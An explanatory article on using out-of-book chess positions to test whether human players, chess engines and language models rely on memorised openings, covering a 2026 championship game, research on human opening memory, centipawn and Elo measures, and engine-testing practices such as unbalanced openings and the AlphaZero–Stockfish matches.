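# Out-of-book chess as a test of whether an AI system's competence outlasts what it has memorised

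## What does it mean to be out of book, and what is the test supposed to show?

A chess game is out of book once a move leaves the opening sequences that players have recorded, studied and memorised. Until then a player can rely on memory, but afterwards they have to work out their moves during the game. This change interests AI researchers because a program that plays good moves may be skilled or may have seen those moves before, and the moves alone do not show which. The question is most pressing for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their training text includes a great deal of chess. Comparing play before and after a game leaves book looks like a way to distinguish skill from memory.

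### One game, move by move

The fourth game of the 2026 World Chess Championship, between the champion Gukesh Dommaraju (White) and the challenger Javokhir Sindarov, went out of book early. In chess notation, a capital letter stands for a piece (N for the knight, no letter for a pawn) and is followed by the square it moves to, x marks a capture, and O-O is castling. The players began with the standard moves 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nf6, the Petroff Defence, which had been played in several earlier championship matches, and continued with 3.d4 Nxe4 4.dxe5 d5, also standard.

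Then Gukesh played 5.Be2, a bishop move that hardly anyone chooses there. The free chess server Lichess, in *WCC 2026 Round 4* (2026), called it a near-novelty. Sindarov spent 18 minutes on his reply, 5...Nc6. After 6.O-O a6 7.Nc3 Be6 8.Be3 Be7, Gukesh played 9.Qb1, moving his queen sideways to a square where it appears to do nothing.

Castling is Black's natural move here, but it is a mistake. White replies 10.Nxd5 Bxd5 11.c4. The pawn attacks the bishop on d5, and by leaving c2 it also opens the diagonal from White's queen to the black knight on e4, which only that bishop defends. Black loses one of the two pieces, and White comes out ahead. Sindarov had no memorised answer. He thought for about eight minutes, saw the trap, took the knight on c3 instead and drew on move 34. A human player who leaves the book therefore uses up clock time and risks errors that a remembered line would have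 prevented.

### Where the book ends

Opening theory, or "the book", is the body of recorded and memorised opening sequences. In some openings it runs past move 30. A novelty is a move not previously recorded in that position. The exit point is the move at which a game leaves the book. It depends on which records you consult and how often a position must occur in them to count as known.

Gukesh's game has more than one exit point for this reason. If "known" means common, the game left the book at 5.Be2. If it means played at least once before, the exit may have come later. The Indian news agency IANS, in *World Chess Championship* (2026), called 9.Qb1 "hitherto unplayed", which would put the exit at move 9 at the latest. (IANS also gave the game 38 moves, four too many, so its claim calls for some caution.) The exit can also be placed where each player's own preparation ended. Sindarov's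 clock suggests that his stopped at move 5. Lichess took Gukesh's clock as a sign that he too had left his specific preparation by 9.Qb1, but the grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen pointed out that Gukesh had foreseen the sequence from Black's sixth move to his eighth.

A game from the 2026 Candidates Tournament shows the difference between records and memory more clearly. In Esipenko–Giri, Lichess' *2026 Candidates Rounds 1-11* marks Giri's eleventh move as Black, king to d7, as a novelty and gives king to f8 as the earlier choice. Giri had prepared the novelty and played it immediately, so he was still playing from memory even though the database would count him as out of book. This problem is worse when testing a machine, because a model's memory is harder to check than a database.

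Researchers deal with this by specifying a database and a threshold. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) treated a position as familiar only if it occurred at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games by strong players since 1952. Such work often counts in plies, where a ply is one move by one side, so 5.Be2 was the ninth ply of Gukesh's game and 9.Qb1 the seventeenth.

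### Writing positions down and scoring moves

Two text formats carry chess between people and programs. PGN lists the moves of a game in order, under header lines that name the players and the event, and it allows comments; Giri's novelty carries the code `$146`, which stands for "novelty". FEN describes a single position. After Gukesh's 5.Be2 it reads:

`rnbqkb1r/ppp2ppp/8/3pP3/4n3/5N2/PPP1BPPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 1 5`

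The FEN string lists the board from Black's back rank to White's. Capital letters are white pieces, small letters are black pieces, and digits give the number of empty squares. The rest records that Black is to move, which castling rights remain, and some counters. Unlike a PGN text, a FEN string doesn't show how the game reached its position.

An engine is a chess program, such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, and the best engines have long been far stronger than any human. In tests of this kind an engine can be one of the players, or it can be the judge. As a judge it evaluates a position in pawns or in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the centipawn loss of a move is the amount by which that move worsens the evaluation for the side that made it. Pleiss and colleagues compute it as

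loss = min(max(0, evaluation before − evaluation after), 1,000)

with both evaluations taken from the mover's side. The formula turns any apparent gain into zero and caps the damage at 1,000.

One of their examples is the Ruy López, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, with Black to move. Stockfish's best move is 3...Nf6, which it evaluates at −28 centipawns from Black's side. The reply 3...a6, the Morphy Defence, takes Black to −41, a loss of 13. The reply 3...Nd4, Bird's Defence, takes Black to −71, a loss of 43.

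On the rough scale that Pleiss and colleagues give, a move that loses under 10 centipawns is as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses 10 to 50 is a minor inaccuracy. By that scale, 3...a6 is a minor inaccuracy, though it is one of the best-known moves in opening theory. Bird's Defence is also a book move, and a worse one, so a player can recall theory correctly and still lose centipawns. A program that picked legal moves at random happened to play 3...Nf6, Stockfish's first choice. One position proves very little, so the researchers averaged over 500 positions for each level of familiarity.

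An Elo rating measures a player's strength from game results. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to average 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. Sindarov began the match at 2782 and Gukesh at 2710, so Sindarov's expected score was about 0.60 points per game. Only rating differences within the same pool of opponents are meaningful, so website ratings and international tournament ratings are not on the same scale.

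Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces into one of 960 starting arrangements. This makes most opening theory useless from the first move, so the variant is an obvious way to take a player out of book.

### How a language model comes to output a move

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers collect an enormous body of writing, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. Developers then usually train the model further on answers that people or automatic checks have rated. Many current models also generate long intermediate working, which researchers call reasoning, before the answer.

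Chess appears in a language model's training data as text, such as game records, opening manuals and forum arguments about the Petroff. A model trained on such text will give "Bb5" a high probability after the characters "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.", whether or not anyone set out to teach it chess.

A tester describes a position in the prompt and reads the model's move from its reply. Pleiss and colleagues gave the position as a FEN string, asked for the best move in two standard notations with a justification of at most three sentences, and forbade web searches and other tools. A script then extracted the move and checked whether it was legal. A conventional engine chooses from a list of legal moves that its own code has generated, but a language model generates text, which may describe an illegal move. In the Ruy López example, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, moved Black's queen to c8, where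 Black's own bishop was standing.

A model's training distribution is the range of examples in its training data and how often each kind occurred. The position after 3.Bb5 must have occurred very many times, in game records and in prose, while almost any position from the thirtieth move of an ordinary game will have occurred once or never. Familiarity is an estimate of where a position falls between these extremes. It can only be estimated because the leading developers do not publish their training data, and because a model can draw on near-matches as well as exact ones, which leaves no clear boundary between positions in its book and positions outside it.

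### The inference and how it can fail

An out-of-book test shows whether a player's strength rested on recall by checking whether that strength holds or collapses after the exit point.

Pleiss and colleagues give this a mathematical form. They define memorisation as accurate performance on inputs from the training distribution, and generalisation as accurate performance on inputs from a different distribution. Their generalisation gap is a ratio:

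R = average loss on unfamiliar positions / average loss on familiar positions

Suppose a player loses an average of 20 centipawns a move in familiar positions and 22 in unfamiliar ones. R, the ratio of the unfamiliar loss to the familiar loss, is then 1.1, and almost all of the skill has carried over. If the player loses 200 in unfamiliar positions, R is 10. The test also requires that the player beat random choice in familiar positions, because a player who is equally bad everywhere would also score close to 1.

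These definitions describe when a player does well, but the test is used to infer why. A player who worked out every move afresh, with no memory of openings, would also do well in the Ruy López and so would count as strong at memorisation under these definitions. Good play in book positions is therefore not evidence of recall unless it is compared with play in other positions, and that comparison can mislead in both directions.

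A model may keep playing well out of book without being skilled at working things out, because a position missing from every database can still resemble thousands of recorded games in its pawn structure and piece placement. If the model's play collapses, reliance on memory is only one possible explanation. The unfamiliar positions may simply be harder, so that a player with no book would also do worse in them. The text format may be unfamiliar, since a model trained mostly on PGN may stumble over FEN whatever the position is. Or the model may be imitating weak play, since its original training rewarded predicting what people write, and games that take a strange turn early often continue with poor moves.

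### Obeying the rules, choosing good moves, winning games

"Strength" also needs a definition, because a test may measure whether the moves are legal, how good the legal moves are, or how the games end.

Pleiss and colleagues built artificial positions by scattering pieces over the board. In one of them, White's king is in check, and the right move is to step out of it, which leaves White better by more than three pawns. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and left the king in check, which is illegal. GPT-5, at a moderate reasoning setting, answered the check with a legal knight capture that left White in a losing position, a loss of 992 on the study's scale. The study scores an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 because it forfeits the game, so the two answers look almost identical on the combined scale. Pleiss and colleagues therefore also report the share of moves that are legal and the quality of the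 legal moves alone. They regard a rise in illegal moves as firmer evidence that a model has failed to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position but the difficulty of finding a good move varies.

Results also depend on the opponent. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a network that had learned chess by copying recorded moves. The network followed the rules reliably even in positions far from its training data. Its strategy adapted only in part to Chess960 and to Horde, a variant in which one side has a large number of pawns instead of the usual pieces. Yet against players on Lichess it did nearly as well at Chess960 as at standard chess. One likely reason is that its human opponents couldn't rely on memorised openings in Chess960 either, and a player whose moves get worse will score the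 same if the opponents' moves get worse by as much.

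## How much do human players rely on memorised openings?

In tournament games between players of average to master strength, each side makes about eight moves from opening theory before one of them departs from it. Chassy and Gobet (2011) estimated this in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* by finding where play left theory in 76,562 games from 2008. Their figures provide a human baseline for judging a machine's reliance on memory, but they don't show how well people play once they run out of memorised moves.

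### How long the memorised part lasts

Chassy and Gobet took games from the large database in Fritz 12, a commercial chess program, and kept those in which both players were rated between 1600 and 2399. They compared each game with Fritz's tree of opening moves that people have played or analysed, to find which player left the tree first and at what ply. They assumed that this player had known the theory up to that point. If White answers 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 with 3.a4, and the tree contains no such move, White gets credit for knowing four plies.

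The average game lasted 78.73 plies, of which 16.76, or 21%, were opening theory. Stronger players followed theory for longer. The mean rose steadily, by about 1.3 plies for every 200 rating points, from 14.26 plies for Class B players (rated 1600–1799) to 18.01 for masters (here 2200–2399). That difference is smaller than the standard deviation within each class, which was about six or seven plies, so the point at which a single game leaves theory is weak evidence of a player's strength.

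The assumption behind these numbers can understate or overstate how much a player has memorised. A player may leave the tree on purpose with a prepared novelty, as Giri did against Esipenko, and still be playing from memory. The opponent may also have known the line well past that point. But a player may find a theoretical move without having learned it.

Chassy and Gobet think this last case is rare. Earlier research had put the number of moves a master might plausibly play in a position at 1.76 on average, so they calculated the chance of producing an 18-ply sequence by picking among such moves at random:

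(1 / 1.76)^18.01 ≈ 0.00004

But this is the chance of producing one particular sequence. A game stays in book as long as it follows any line in the tree, which usually offers several moves in the early positions, so a sensible player with no opening knowledge could stay in book for longer than the calculation suggests. Their other argument is better. Players at these levels make several errors in a game, and it would be odd if they regularly found the recommended moves in complicated openings without help from memory. Still, some of the 16.76 plies probably come from ordinary good sense, and the game records don't show how many.

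### From 18 plies to 100,000 moves

A player can't choose the opponent's moves, so knowing theory to a depth of 18 plies means knowing many sequences. Chassy and Gobet tried to estimate how many moves a player has to memorise. They call this knowledge monochrestic, or single-use, because each item applies to only one position. An example is knowing that 3...a6 is a good answer to the Ruy López. Polychrestic, or multiple-use, knowledge covers principles, strategies and tactical patterns that apply in many positions, such as using a knight to attack a king and a queen at once.

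In the main model, a player prepares exactly one move for every position in which it is his turn, and the opponent always has n moves worth preparing for. If n = 2 and the player is White, he has one first move, Black has two replies, White has one prepared answer to each, and Black has two replies to each answer. The number of moves at successive plies is then 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8 and so on, up to 512 at ply 18, for a total of 1,533. As Black, the player faces the branching one ply earlier, so the series is 2, 2, 4, 4 and so on, up to 512, 512, for a total of 2,044. A master with one repertoire for each colour therefore needs 3,577 moves.

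With three replies instead of two, the same master needs 98,410.

| Class | Rating | Mean theoretical plies | Moves to learn, two replies | Moves to learn, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class B | 1600–1799 | 14.26 | 889 | 10,930 |
| Class A | 1800–1999 | 15.58 | 1,785 | 32,800 |
| Candidate masters | 2000–2199 | 16.71 | 2,553 | 59,044 |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 18.01 | 3,577 | 98,410 |

(The calculation rounds the depths to whole plies. For Class A with two replies the paper prints 2,297, but its own formula gives 1,785.)

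The well-known conclusion that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves depends on assuming three replies rather than two, which makes the estimate more than 27 times larger. Four replies would give about 1.1 million. Chassy and Gobet took the figure of two from earlier work on master games, and added the figure of three because computers have since shown that many moves once thought unplayable are playable. That is a reasonable argument for a number above two, but not for three in particular. They acknowledge that the number of moves to consider is large in the first few moves and often only one later, and that players study some lines far more deeply than others. They expect these errors to roughly cancel out, but don't test this.

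The total also includes the opponent's moves. If one counts only the moves that the player himself has to produce, 98,410 falls to 39,364.

Two comparisons make a figure in the tens of thousands believable. The psychologist Neil Charness had earlier estimated from opening encyclopedias that grandmasters know about 1,200 sequences of 20 plies, or 24,000 moves. In a study of two strong masters' memory for their own games, both recognised positions so reliably that Chassy and Gobet credit each with remembering at least 30,000 plies. The evidence that a typical master has memorised 100,000 opening moves is much weaker than the evidence for the 18 plies.

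### What players know apart from sequences

Book knowledge is useless once the opponent plays an unrecorded move, but a master still plays better than a beginner. Psychologists have mostly explained this by chunking. In a standard experiment, a player sees a position for about five seconds and then rebuilds it from memory. William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a master placed the pieces in larger groups than weaker players did. They proposed that players who practise store many such groups, or chunks, in long-term memory, such as a castled king behind its three pawns. Some chunks also bring to mind a move that tends to be good when they appear, so they help players choose moves as well as recall positions. Later versions of the theory add templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary.

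Estimates of the number of chunks an expert needs range from 10,000 to 300,000. They come from computer simulations of the recall task, so they are no more certain than the estimates for opening moves. There is more direct evidence that chunks are linked to skill. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) identified chunks by having people recall positions repeatedly, and found that among rated players, stronger players' largest chunks were bigger.

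Strong players' advantage in remembering chess positions shrinks when the pieces are placed at random, as expected if they rely on familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed the experiments and found that they generally keep a small one even on random boards, although textbooks have often reported that the advantage disappears. One possible reason is that random placement sometimes produces a familiar group of pieces by accident. So even an out-of-book test with scrambled positions doesn't exclude everything a player has learned, and the same caution applies to the artificial positions that Pleiss and colleagues gave to language models.

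Strong players also calculate. Chassy and Gobet describe research in which stronger players, given very complex positions and enough time to think, searched deeper and considered many more positions than weaker players did. In simple positions, or when short of time, experts rely mostly on recognising patterns. So when a human player leaves the book, the quality of their play depends on both pattern recognition and search.

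### How much worse experts play outside their own openings

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which players who specialised in different openings recalled positions and solved chess problems, some from their own speciality and some from outside it (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009, *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*). *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014), a later paper on video games, describes the design in more detail. The players ranged from candidate masters to grandmasters and were in two groups, each specialising in a different defence. Everyone saw positions from both defences, as well as neutral positions that were hard to assign to any opening.

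All but one of the players did best on positions from their own opening. The gap was about one standard deviation of chess skill, which is 200 Elo points on the scale that Chassy and Gobet use. They put it in terms of titles: a grandmaster outside her speciality performs like a master. Under the Elo formula, a player who loses 200 points of strength against a previously equal opponent can expect to score 0.24 points per game instead of 0.50. (This only illustrates the size of the effect, since the experiment used recall and problem-solving and not whole games.)

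The two-group design matters because each position was familiar to one group and unfamiliar to the other. If the positions from one defence happened to be harder, they were harder for both groups, so difficulty alone could not have made each group do better on the positions it knew. Comparing one player's moves before and after the exit point does not rule out difficulty in this way.

Whether the result is a loss or a gain depends on the baseline. Bilalić and colleagues describe it as a gain, with specialists performing in their own area like players one standard deviation stronger. The later paper describes it as a drop outside that area. A player's rating comes mostly from games in openings he knew, so it already includes some of the benefit of familiarity, and neither description is a better measure of his "true" strength.

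The players also searched deeply along a few lines inside their speciality, but outside it they considered more moves and looked less far ahead. An expert who recognises a position knows which moves to take seriously, and without that knowledge he has to work to find them. This suggests that familiarity helps people calculate as well as recall, and that memory and skill may not be cleanly separable even in humans.

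It is less clear how much this advantage is worth in actual games. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston, 2023) analysed 123 million games by almost a million players on Lichess. Experts repeated their favourite openings more than beginners did, but most players reached their favourite in only about 10–30% of their games, because the opponent's moves also determine the opening. Many players had a better record with their second favourite opening than with their favourite, and this was more common among strong players than among weak ones. This result doesn't contradict the experiment, because opponents may also know a popular opening well, in which case familiarity helps both sides and doesn't show up in either side's results.

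### Rating players without the opening

Researchers who rate human players by the quality of their moves also have to avoid mistaking memorisation for skill, so they usually assess only the moves played after the opening.

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, compared fourteen world champions, from Steinitz to Kramnik, using more than 37,000 positions from their title matches. They scored each champion by average loss per move, as measured by the engine Crafty. The full paper, *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, starts its analysis of each game at move 12, because engines of the time evaluated early positions badly and because counting the opening would have favoured recent champions, who had inherited far more theory than Steinitz.

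Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, started earlier, at move 9. They explain in a draft of the paper that the moves before this often repeat from game to game and count as common opening theory. Regan called the exact number an "arbitrary choice" in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012).

Chassy and Gobet's data show that these cut-offs still let book moves through. Move 9 starts at ply 17, and masters stayed in theory for 18 plies on average, so a typical master game was still in book when Regan and Haworth began to count. Move 12 starts at ply 23, which is less than one standard deviation beyond the masters' mean, so many games would still have been in theory there too, and world champions prepare more deeply than masters do. Regan accepts this. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, he and two colleagues answer the objection that today's players owe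 part of their strength to databases by saying that they judge moves "irrespective of their provenance". That policy is sensible for measuring how well a person plays, but finding out where the moves came from requires knowing when each game left book.

Regan and Haworth's method is useful for a different reason: it connects move quality to Elo ratings. They collected games in which both players had ratings close to a round number such as 2700 or 1600, and had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate nearly every legal move in each position. They then fitted a model of how likely a player is to choose each move. If δ is the amount by which a move falls short of the best one, the model computes

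y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and gives the move a probability of p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move. All the probabilities must add up to 1. The parameter s describes how well a player notices small differences between moves, and a smaller s means a stronger player. The parameter c describes how consistently he avoids bad ones.

If the best move in an even position has a 50% chance of being played, the values fitted to players rated 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513) give a move a tenth of a pawn worse about a 13% chance. The values for players rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436) give it about 22%. In all the 2006–2009 data, the 2700 group chose Rybka's top-ranked move 56.3% of the time and the 1600 group 42.9%.

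The same work found two effects that could make a player seem to get worse after the exit point even if their skill hasn't changed. First, players make larger engine-measured errors when the position is unbalanced. In many kinds of event, players who were ahead by only half a pawn had an average error 60–70% higher than in level positions. Positions tend to stay close to level in the opening but often don't later, so average error would rise after the exit for this reason alone. Regan and Haworth correct for this by shrinking evaluation differences when one side is already ahead. Second, because of the clock, errors rise sharply as players approach move 40, the standard time control, and fall back after move 41.

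Guid and Bratko found that Capablanca had the lowest average error of all the champions, but he also tended to reach simple positions, in which everyone makes fewer errors. When they estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, they repeated the analysis with stronger engines and got much the same ranking. The difficulty of the positions is therefore a more serious worry for a before-and-after comparison than the strength of the engine.

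### What size of drop would be normal?

One way to find out is to compare the quality of people's moves in standard chess and in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, while allowing for the difficulty of the starting positions. Even a perfect match between people's Chess960 and standard ratings would not show that they play equally well in both, because ratings, like game results, do not reveal a decline that all players share. Knowledge that applies to many positions also carries over to Chess960 to some extent. Castling puts the king and rook on the same squares as in standard chess, so familiar patterns around the king can return after a few moves.

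Combining two of the studies above gives a rough figure. Bilalić and colleagues found a gap of about 200 rating points between play in familiar and less familiar positions. In Regan and Haworth's data for 2006–2009, the average error was 0.056 pawns for players rated 2700, 0.071 at 2500, 0.088 at 2300 and 0.102 at 2100, so average error rises by about 15–30% for each 200-point drop in rating. A skilled human playing outside his own openings would therefore have an R (Pleiss and colleagues' ratio of unfamiliar to familiar loss) of somewhere around 1.2.

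This is only a guide to scale. Regan and Haworth's correction shrinks large blunders, so plain centipawn loss would probably give a higher ratio. The positions in the experiment were also ones that any master would find reasonable, even if he didn't specialise in them, and he might make larger errors in stranger positions. But a machine with an R of 1.2 would be showing about the same weakness as expert humans, so that result wouldn't establish that it had only memorised its chess. The average error of a player rated 1600 is only about 2.4 times that of a player rated 2700. An R of 10 would be hard to explain as the normal effect of unfamiliarity, but the positions might simply be much harder. Ruling that out would require having people play the same positions, which studies of language models have generally not done.

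## How are chess engines compared when opening books are taken out of play?

A conventional chess engine keeps its memorised openings in a separate file, which testers can delete to examine calculation separately from memory. This makes engines better suited to an out-of-book test than grandmasters or language models, whose memorised openings can't be removed this way. Testers found it harder to decide where the games should start, and that choice can change the result a great deal.

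### What an engine's book is

An engine's opening book is a lookup table. In the widely used Polyglot format, described in Debian's *Polyglot book format*, each 16-byte entry contains an eight-byte number computed from the position, a two-byte move, a two-byte weight for that move and four bytes for learning data. On its turn, the program computes the number for the current position and looks it up. If the table has an entry, the program plays a stored move without searching for one itself. The sample book in python-chess' *Polyglot opening book reading* has three equally weighted entries for the starting position, 1.e4, 1.d4 and 1.c4, so a program that picks moves in proportion to their weights would play each a third of the time.

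When the table has no entry for a position, the engine is out of book and has to search. It tries its possible moves and the opponent's replies, evaluates the resulting positions, and picks the move that does best against the strongest replies. The point where an engine leaves its book is therefore exact, while a human player's is very hard to locate.

Opening books can make an engine much stronger. According to an account quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Opening Book*, Ken Thompson spent an hour a day for almost three years typing published opening lines into his chess machine, Belle. The finished book held about 300,000 moves, and Belle played much better. A more recent program, Brainfish, is ordinary Stockfish with a book called Cerebellum added, according to its developers' *Faq*. A match between Brainfish and plain Stockfish would measure how much strength the book adds, because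 the two share the same search.

### Forcing a computer out of its book

Opponents could take a chess computer out of its opening book by playing moves the book didn't contain. At the 1977 World Computer Chess Championship, 14 of the 16 programs had books. Dark Horse, one of the two without a book, beat the program Chaos partly by choosing an unusual opening.

The best-known attempt to get a chess engine out of its prepared lines came in 1997, when world champion Garry Kasparov played IBM's Deep Blue. He opened the third game with 1.d3, a modest pawn move that leading players hardly ever choose. The game was drawn, and Kasparov lost the match 3½–2½.

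A move like 1.d3 can leave a computer without stored replies, but it does not weaken the computer's search, which was Deep Blue's great strength. The game may also soon return to familiar positions. After 1.d3 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.c4, Kasparov had reached a position that also arises from the English Opening, by 1.c4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d3. An engine whose book stores positions instead of move sequences can recognise such a position and return to its book.

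By playing the move, Kasparov also gave up some of White's usual initiative and most of his own opening preparation, which was among the deepest in the world. The draw is therefore weak evidence of how strong Deep Blue was without its book.

### Giving every engine the same openings

Engine testers used to run long matches in which each program used its own opening book. New programs often beat older ones straight from the opening because their books were more up to date, according to ChessBase's *test your engines the silver openings suite*. Some books contained "killer" lines aimed at a particular rival. A program could therefore gain rating points without any improvement to its engine.

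The English grandmaster John Nunn selected ten opening positions for comparing engines without their opening books. Two engines play each position twice, once with each colour. ChessBase's *Nunn Match* treats the result as valid only if the tester reports exactly 20 games, because a tester who could pick which games to submit could determine which engine wins.

Ten positions turned out to be too few. They missed many types of opening, and from some positions the top engines all chose the same next moves, so the games began the same way. The later Silver suite has 50 positions. Its compiler tried each candidate on several leading engines and rejected it if they all chose the same continuation.

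Rating lists, which rank hundreds of engines from very large numbers of games, adopted a looser version of the idea. Under the rules of CCRL (the Computer Chess Rating Lists), testers switch off the engines' own books and exclude any engine whose book can't be switched off. All the engines in a match then use the same general-purpose book, which can cover at most 12 moves a side, or 24 plies. The masters in Chassy and Gobet's data stayed in theory for about 18 plies, so a CCRL game can begin deep inside human opening theory. The rule is meant to equalise the engines' opening knowledge rather than to make the positions unfamiliar.

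The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) select every opening position, and each pair of engines plays each position twice in a row, with colours reversed. In a 100-game test match they once held between leading engines, 88% of the games fell into five of the 500 standard opening categories. The organisers admit that few engines would reach most of the assigned positions on their own. They want to see how engines perform in unexpected positions, especially neural-network engines, which tend to concentrate on favoured lines in training and neglect the rest.

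Once a fixed set of positions is public, developers can tune their programs to it. TCEC's final match avoids this by using a new set each season.

### Why the engines swap colours

An assigned opening may favour one side, so a single game from it is a poor comparison. Suppose that when two equally strong engines play from some opening, White averages 0.70 points per game and Black averages 0.30. If engine A is slightly stronger than engine B, by enough to add 0.05 to its average with either colour, it averages 0.75 with White and 0.35 with Black. Over a pair of games, one with each colour, A therefore averages 1.10 points, or 0.55 per game.

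If *a* is A's advantage (0.05) and *b* is the opening's bonus for White (0.20), A's expected total is

(0.5 + a + b) + (0.5 + a − b) = 1 + 2a

Having the engines swap colours cancels the opening's bias, leaving only the difference in strength. By the Elo formula, a score of 0.55 points per game corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. A tester who always gave A the white pieces would see a score of 0.75 per game and estimate its lead at about 190 Elo points.

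The bias can be far larger. *The Alternative Unofficial UHO 119th Amateur Series Division 1*, by a tester called Modern Times, reports a 14-engine tournament with one-sided openings in which White won 303 of the 728 games and Black won one.

Pairing can't show which player is stronger if an opening is so good for White that White always wins. The pair ends 1–1 even if A is much stronger than B, because a player can't score more than one point in a game and so the bonus no longer simply adds to the score. Pairing also cancels only an advantage that comes from playing a particular colour. If A has memorised the opening from both sides and B has never seen it, A benefits in both games and its memory will look like strength in the total, so testers need to remove the books as well as swap the colours.

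### Why testers choose unfair openings

Top engines now draw almost every game that starts from a level position, so it is hard to tell from such games which engine is stronger. Uski's *Stockfish 17.1* reports a match between two successive versions of Stockfish in which 391 of the 400 games were draws.

To reduce the number of draws, testers start games from positions in which one side, usually White, already has a clear advantage. According to the Stockfish developers, a Stockfish evaluation of 0.0 means that a game between equal engines is almost certain to be drawn, and an advantage of 1.0 means that the better side has a 50% chance of winning. Both engines can make several small errors from a level position and still draw, but near 1.0, where the game is balanced between a draw and a win, a small error can change the result. Most of the 50 openings in the TCEC final of August 2025 had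 evaluations between 0.90 and 1.10, as Chessdom reported in *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025).

Stefan Pohl, a German tester, builds such sets from the first six or eight moves of games between strong human players. His *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* gives results for Stockfish 16 against Torch 1 with different sets. Each row covers 1,000 games, with results shown from Stockfish's side.

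| Starting positions | Wins | Draws | Losses | Stockfish's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 8 moves | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 |
| White ahead by 0.85–0.94, 6 moves | 335 | 569 | 96 | 85 |
| White ahead by 1.00–1.09, 6 moves | 410 | 403 | 187 | 79 |
| White ahead by 1.05–1.14, 8 moves | 430 | 329 | 241 | 67 |

Stockfish's lead was more than five times as large from the mildly unbalanced positions as from the balanced ones, although neither engine had changed. The lead is smaller in the last two rows. Chance could account for much of that drop, but Pohl expects a decline because more of the openings are already won for White and produce 1–1 pairs.

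An Elo difference between engines means little unless the tester also states which openings the engines played. In a 2021 discussion, *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released*, Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the engine Komodo, pointed out that if some testers on a rating list use unbalanced openings and others don't, a top engine's rating will depend on how many of its games came from each group.

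Stockfish's developers adopted one of Pohl's sets in August 2021 for Fishtest, the system in which volunteers' computers play thousands of games to test each proposed change to the program. Pohl announced the switch in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (2021) and expected draws to fall from about 90% to about 50%. According to the proposal he quoted, the new set would, as a side effect, favour changes that help in sharp positions, so the choice of openings would influence how Stockfish played.

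Fishtest scores each pair of games as a unit, with five possible totals from 0 to 2 points. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that this method needs considerably fewer games than counting wins, draws and losses separately.

Some users think the openings have become too one-sided. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, the user PavelChess described a match between two copies of Stockfish, one allowed to search twice as many positions per move as the other. The stronger copy still lost 122 of the 1,000 games, which were played from 500 openings. PavelChess concluded that about a quarter of the openings were too lopsided to reveal the much smaller improvements that Fishtest is meant to detect. The maintainers replied that they were monitoring the problem but saw no urgent need to change the set.

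### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish without losing a game. AlphaZero had started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It combined a search with a neural network that suggested moves and evaluated positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 28 wins, 25 of them with White, and 72 draws.

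The first objections concerned match conditions other than openings. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess* that the fixed limit of one minute a move kept Stockfish from spending extra time on critical decisions. He added that the Stockfish version was a year old and had far too little memory to store the results of its search. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the difference in hardware.

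Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in their full 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on the same number of processor cores as in the TCEC final. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored about 0.57 points per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, compared with about 100 in the first match. Too many conditions had changed to attribute the drop to any one of them.

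The main match began from the normal starting position, as chess24 noted, which raised a question of fairness about openings. Neither program had a book, but AlphaZero had discovered the common human openings in its games against itself and played them often during training. What it had learned was stored in the same network that it used to judge every other position, so nobody could delete it. Stockfish had to work out its opening moves during the game. Some testers therefore wanted a varied set of assigned openings, as on the rating lists. Others replied that AlphaZero would never have entered many of those positions by choice.

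Both sides had a reasonable argument, because they wanted to measure different things. A match from the starting position tests the whole player, including its skill at steering towards positions that suit it, while assigned openings test how well it plays positions that someone else has picked.

In matches reported in the 2018 paper, AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of the most popular human openings. It also won a match that started from the positions used in the 2016 TCEC final, though both programs lost more games in that match because many of the positions were unbalanced. AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish that used the Cerebellum book.

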